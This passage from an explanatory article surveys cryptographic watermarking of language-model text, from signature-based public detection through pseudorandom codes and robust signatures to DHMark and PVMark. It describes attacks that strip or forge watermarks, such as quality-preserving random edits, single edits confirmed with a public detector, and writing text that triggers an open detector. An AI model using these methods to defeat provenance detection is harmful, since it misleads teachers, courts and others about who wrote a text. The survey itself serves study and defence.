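Their scheme may need as much text as a signature does. Fairoze and colleagues set the scheme's security parameter λ to 16 in their sample texts. With 17 bits per token and 3.5 bits of entropy per token, the expected score passes the detection threshold after about 750 tokens, or 3,000 characters, which is close to the length of the shortest signed segment. But λ = 16 is very strict, because it places the threshold 16 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text. A provider that accepted more false alarms could lower the threshold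 and detect much shorter texts.

A green-list detector can report weak evidence for a short or heavily edited text, and the evidence gets stronger as the text gets longer. A signature detector reports nothing until it has a complete segment, and then its answer is close to certain. This makes signatures much more useful in a dispute about a long, unedited report than to a teacher checking a 300-word answer that a student has lightly rewritten.

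### Can any watermark survive a determined attacker?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that an attacker can remove any secret-key watermark if he can judge the quality of an output and has a way to make small changes that often preserve that quality. He changes the text slightly, keeps the new version if it is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the result depends very little on the original text, and the detector flags it about as rarely as it flags unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

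*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) revisits the result and states its conditions. Small changes must be able to lead from any sufficiently good answer to any other without passing through a bad one, and the walk must not settle into a fixed cycle. Both conditions must hold for every prompt and at every quality level above a minimum. They seem plausible for a loose essay but less so for a sonnet or a working program, where most small changes make the result worse. Aiming for high quality also lowers the attacker's chance of success, which is limited to roughly half of the maximum if he targets output of median quality.

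Christ and colleagues also show that any undetectable watermark can be removed, given fairly strong access to the model and a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.

Fairoze and colleagues reply that the impossibility theorem applies to "strong" watermarks, which are meant to survive any change that preserves quality, while they claim only weak robustness. This is correct, but weak robustness offers much less protection. An attacker can remove the watermark with one edit per segment instead of a long random walk, and can run the public detector to confirm that it is gone. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that an unrestricted attacker can easily remove the watermark, and they recommend the scheme for long texts where robustness is not a concern.

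## Have later schemes made public detection robust?

Almost any edit inside a signed segment destroys the signature watermark. Later designers have tried to fix this in several ways, but they first had to decide whether a detector used to assign blame should tolerate edits at all. Suppose a model writes a harmless restaurant review and somebody makes it libellous by changing four words. A robust detector would still attribute the review to the model. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, therefore use two detectors: one that tolerates edits, which suits a teacher looking for plagiarism, and one that fails on edited text, which suits a court that wants to know whether a model wrote these exact words.

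### A robust detector with a secret key

Their robust detector relies on a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the decoding key. The designer picks many small, secret sets of positions and builds the code so that every codeword has an even number of ones in each set. The encoder then flips some of the codeword's bits at random. Recognising these noisy codewords without knowing the sets is closely related to learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

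The key holder only has to count the even sets. In an unrelated string, about half are even. If each set has ten positions and a tenth of the codeword's bits are wrong, about 55.4% are even. With 10,000 sets, that is about 5,540 even sets, compared with an expected 5,000 in an unrelated string, with a standard deviation of 50.

To watermark text, the program uses the codeword in place of the random numbers that normally choose each bit. If the model gives a 30% chance that the next bit is 1, the program writes a 1 with 60% probability when the codeword bit is 1, and never when it is 0. The codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so the overall chance is still 30%. But the text becomes a noisy copy of the codeword. Predictable passages and later edits add noise.

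Christ and Gunn prove that the watermark survives random changes to any fixed share of the bits below one half, as long as the text has enough entropy. Under a further assumption, roughly that the text doesn't repeat itself much, it also survives random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. No earlier undetectable watermark tolerated a constant rate of errors. The theorems hold for sufficiently long texts but don't give practical lengths.

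The security proof needs either a strong form of the parity assumption or the ordinary form plus a second, less standard assumption. In an earlier version of the paper, Christ and Gunn used the second assumption with parameters for which it is false. An anonymous reviewer pointed out the error, and they corrected it without losing any results.

### Which key is public?

Christ and Gunn call some of their codes "public-key", which is easy to misread because the encoding key is public and the decoding key is secret. This is useful for hidden messages, which anyone can send but only the key holder can read. A publicly detectable watermark needs a secret key for embedding and a public key for detection. If a provider used a public-key code and published the encoding key, anyone could add the watermark but only the provider could detect it.

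Publishing the decoding key instead does not solve the problem, because anyone who knows the secret sets can find strings in which every set has even parity and write text that follows one of them.

### Attribution that fails on purpose

For public attribution, Christ and Gunn combine the code with a digital signature. After each stretch of text, the program signs everything it has generated so far and uses the code to embed the signature in the next stretch. The public algorithm tries to decode a signature at every position. If it finds one that is valid for all the text before that position, it returns that text as the model's output.

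The text carrying a signature can therefore contain many errors, whereas in the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues one changed letter there scrambles everything after it. The signed text must still match the original exactly. Changing the first word of an answer invalidates every signature in it, because they all cover that word, but changing a word on the third page leaves the signatures on the first two pages valid. All the text the algorithm returns is signed, while the original scheme signs only about half a percent of a segment.

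The published algorithm also has two weaknesses that seem easy to fix. It works only if the signed text begins where the document begins, so adding a sentence in front of the answer defeats it. A detector could try every starting point, but this would take more computation. The algorithm also stops at the first valid signature, which covers the shortest signed passage, although the definition requires it to return nearly all the text that later signatures cover. Searching from the end would fix this.

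A more serious limitation is that the public gets one test that resists forgery and another that tolerates edits, but no test that does both. The public algorithm has to decode the signatures, so the setup procedure includes the code's key in the public key, and the robust detector uses the same key. Once the provider publishes it, anyone can run the robust detector, but anyone can also write text that triggers it, as with open green lists. The proof of robustness also assumes that the errors do not depend on the key, so it no longer covers an attacker who uses the key to choose his edits.

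### A signature that tolerates edits

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, by Lin, Shahabi and Song, aims to combine the two. Text should pass the detector if and only if it is close to something the model wrote. "Close" means that two bit strings of equal length differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions.

An ordinary hash cannot show whether two texts are close, because changing one letter produces an unrelated hash. Lin and her colleagues use a property-preserving hash, which Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019. Anyone can compare two of these hashes to learn whether the original texts were close. Even someone who knows the hash function cannot feasibly find two texts for which the comparison gives the wrong answer.

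The robust signature of a block y consists of its hash and an ordinary signature of that hash:

σ = (h(y), Sign(h(y)))

Given σ and a possibly edited block z, the verifier first checks that the ordinary signature is valid for h(y). It then computes h(z) and compares it with h(y) to see whether the blocks are close, so an edited block can pass even if its hash is different.

The proof concerns an attacker whose block passes detection although it is far from every block the provider signed. If his σ contains a hash and signature that the provider never issued together, he has forged an ordinary digital signature. If he reused a genuine σ, he has broken the hash, because the comparison accepted two distant texts as close. Cryptographers assume that both attacks are infeasible. This argument holds no matter how predictable the text is, although robustness still requires entropy.

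In the watermark, the model writes long blocks of equal length, and each block carries the robust signature of the one before. The detector reads a signature from one block and checks it against the previous block, so both have to be close to the originals. A valid pair authenticates only its first block, but the detector can require a longer chain. If ten consecutive blocks pass, the first nine must be close to nine consecutive blocks of a single answer. However, all ten then have to survive with few enough edits.

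### Recovering the original text

This detector would still accept the libellous review, because changing four words makes little difference to the total. But the robust signature lets the verifier reconstruct the model's original text without the model or the prompt.

For example, suppose the hash comparison tolerates one difference, the provider signed 10110, and the edited text is 10010. The verifier flips each bit of the edited text in turn and repeats the comparison. The comparison succeeds only when the verifier flips the third bit, which restores the original, because flipping any other bit creates a second difference. The verifier therefore knows that the third bit was changed. If the edited text has fewer differences than the limit, the verifier first flips bits until the number of differences equals the limit, then tests each bit in the same way.

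A court could then read the harmless review next to the libellous one. This largely answers Christ and Gunn's objection to robust attribution, because a person can judge whether the edits changed the meaning. Lin and colleagues suggest that an instructor could similarly use recovery to see which passages a student copied from a model and judge whether the assignment allowed it. The verifier cannot recover the last block of a chain, because no later block carries its signature.

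### Why the public-key version tolerates fewer edits

A hash that can identify which bits changed in a block of n bits needs to be about n · H(δ) bits long, where δ is the error rate and H(δ) is the Shannon entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability δ. That is 8% of the block's length if δ is 1%, and 47% if δ is 10%. The next block is no longer than the first, yet it has to carry the whole hash despite the same error rate. This is impossible when δ exceeds about 11%, even with perfect codes and a completely unpredictable model.

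If the detector can use a secret key, a pseudorandom code can carry the signature. Such a code can hold bits in proportion to the block's length while correcting a constant fraction of errors, so the watermark tolerates a constant fraction of substitutions. Lin and her colleagues need a stronger code than Christ and Gunn's, one that stays secure when an attacker can submit texts to the encoder and decoder. The code's security guarantee does not cover an attacker who has the decoding key.

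The public-key version therefore falls back on the rejection sampling of Fairoze and colleagues, which hides only a bit or two in each small block of text. Each block needs enough min-entropy, so blocks must get longer as the security requirement rises, and the share of the text available for hidden bits shrinks towards zero. This leaves room only for a shorter hash, which can locate fewer errors.

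The method also tolerates fewer errors in the text that carries the signature. One wrong letter spoils a whole small block, and the first small block in each long one must stay unchanged because the mask depends on it. However, Lin and her colleagues drop the chained hashes, so damage to any other small block no longer spreads.

The densest setting that Fairoze and colleagues tested hides two bits in 16 characters. If a character counts as eight bits, the robust signature can be at most 1/64 as long as the text it signs. By the formula above, the hash could then handle changes to about 0.14% of the bits, or one bit in every 90 characters. Replacing a five-letter word changes around a dozen bits, so the watermark would tolerate roughly one replaced word per 1,000 characters. This is an upper limit, because it leaves no room for the ordinary signature or for error correction. It would still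 be a clear improvement on a scheme that fails after one changed letter.

All of these guarantees apply only to substitutions. An inserted or deleted word shifts every later bit, so the blocks no longer line up. Lin and her colleagues acknowledge that counting changed bits may miss many ways of removing a watermark, and they expect signatures that tolerate insertions and deletions to be achievable. The paper contains definitions, constructions and proofs but no experiments, so nobody yet knows how much text a working version would need.

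Fairoze and different colleagues had studied the same problem for images in February 2025. They showed that robust public detection is possible in principle if a function can map images to short codes that are close only when the images look alike. The functions they tested did not meet this requirement, because an attacker could easily find images that looked different but had similar codes.

### Many weak votes instead of a signature

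*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes the signature out of the text. The provider signs a short record and places it in a public registry. The record contains a payload, 32 bits long by default, and ties it to a stated public context. The text only has to contain statistical evidence for that payload.

The program expands the payload into many one-bit equations. If the payload begins 1011, for example, one equation might state that the first and third bits have an XOR of 0. A labelling function assigns each candidate token a vote on one equation, based on the public context, the token and the few tokens before it. The program makes tokens with correct votes more likely, but changes little or nothing when the next token is nearly certain. The detector takes a majority vote on each equation and compares the results with the signed records.

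This scheme resembles a green list based on a signed message, and it tolerates edits for the same reason a green list does. A changed word corrupts its own vote and those of the next few tokens, but hundreds of other votes remain. The detector also doesn't have to reconstruct the payload from damaged text, because it only checks payloads already in the registry.

Fu and colleagues tested 30 prompts per setting. The detector accepted every unedited text, and 29 or 30 of the 30 texts under each of eight kinds of editing and reuse, including truncation, substitution and copying into another document. It accepted none of the texts in three control conditions, which covered unwatermarked text and text checked against the wrong context.

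These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Zero false alarms in 30 texts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, which would be far too high for a university or a court. By contrast, the signature scheme's false-alarm rate is provably negligible.

DHMark also offers weaker protection against forgery. If anyone can compute the votes, anyone with a language model can favour the same tokens and write new text that supports a payload already in the registry. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that an attacker cannot, except by chance, produce evidence for a payload the provider never signed or for the wrong context, not that the watermark resists someone who optimises a text against the detector. The registry limits which payloads a forger can use, but he can still choose the text, so a positive result could not settle the dispute over the libellous review.

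### Keeping the key secret

PVMark, proposed in October 2025, leaves detection with the provider. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the provider runs an ordinary secret-key detector and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that it ran the detector correctly without learning the key. The scheme is as robust as the underlying detector, and the provider can't lie about the result. But people still depend on the provider to run the test. The patient in the earlier example would still have to hand over her medical summary, and the provider could refuse to test a text that might embarrass it.

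Google's SynthID-Text shows that watermarking can run at very large scale with little added delay, but Aaronson said in October 2025 that outsiders still had to apply to use its detector. Putting the detector on a public web page would remove that step without revealing the key. But it would not address OpenAI's original worry that attackers would use such a page to check whether they had removed the watermark.
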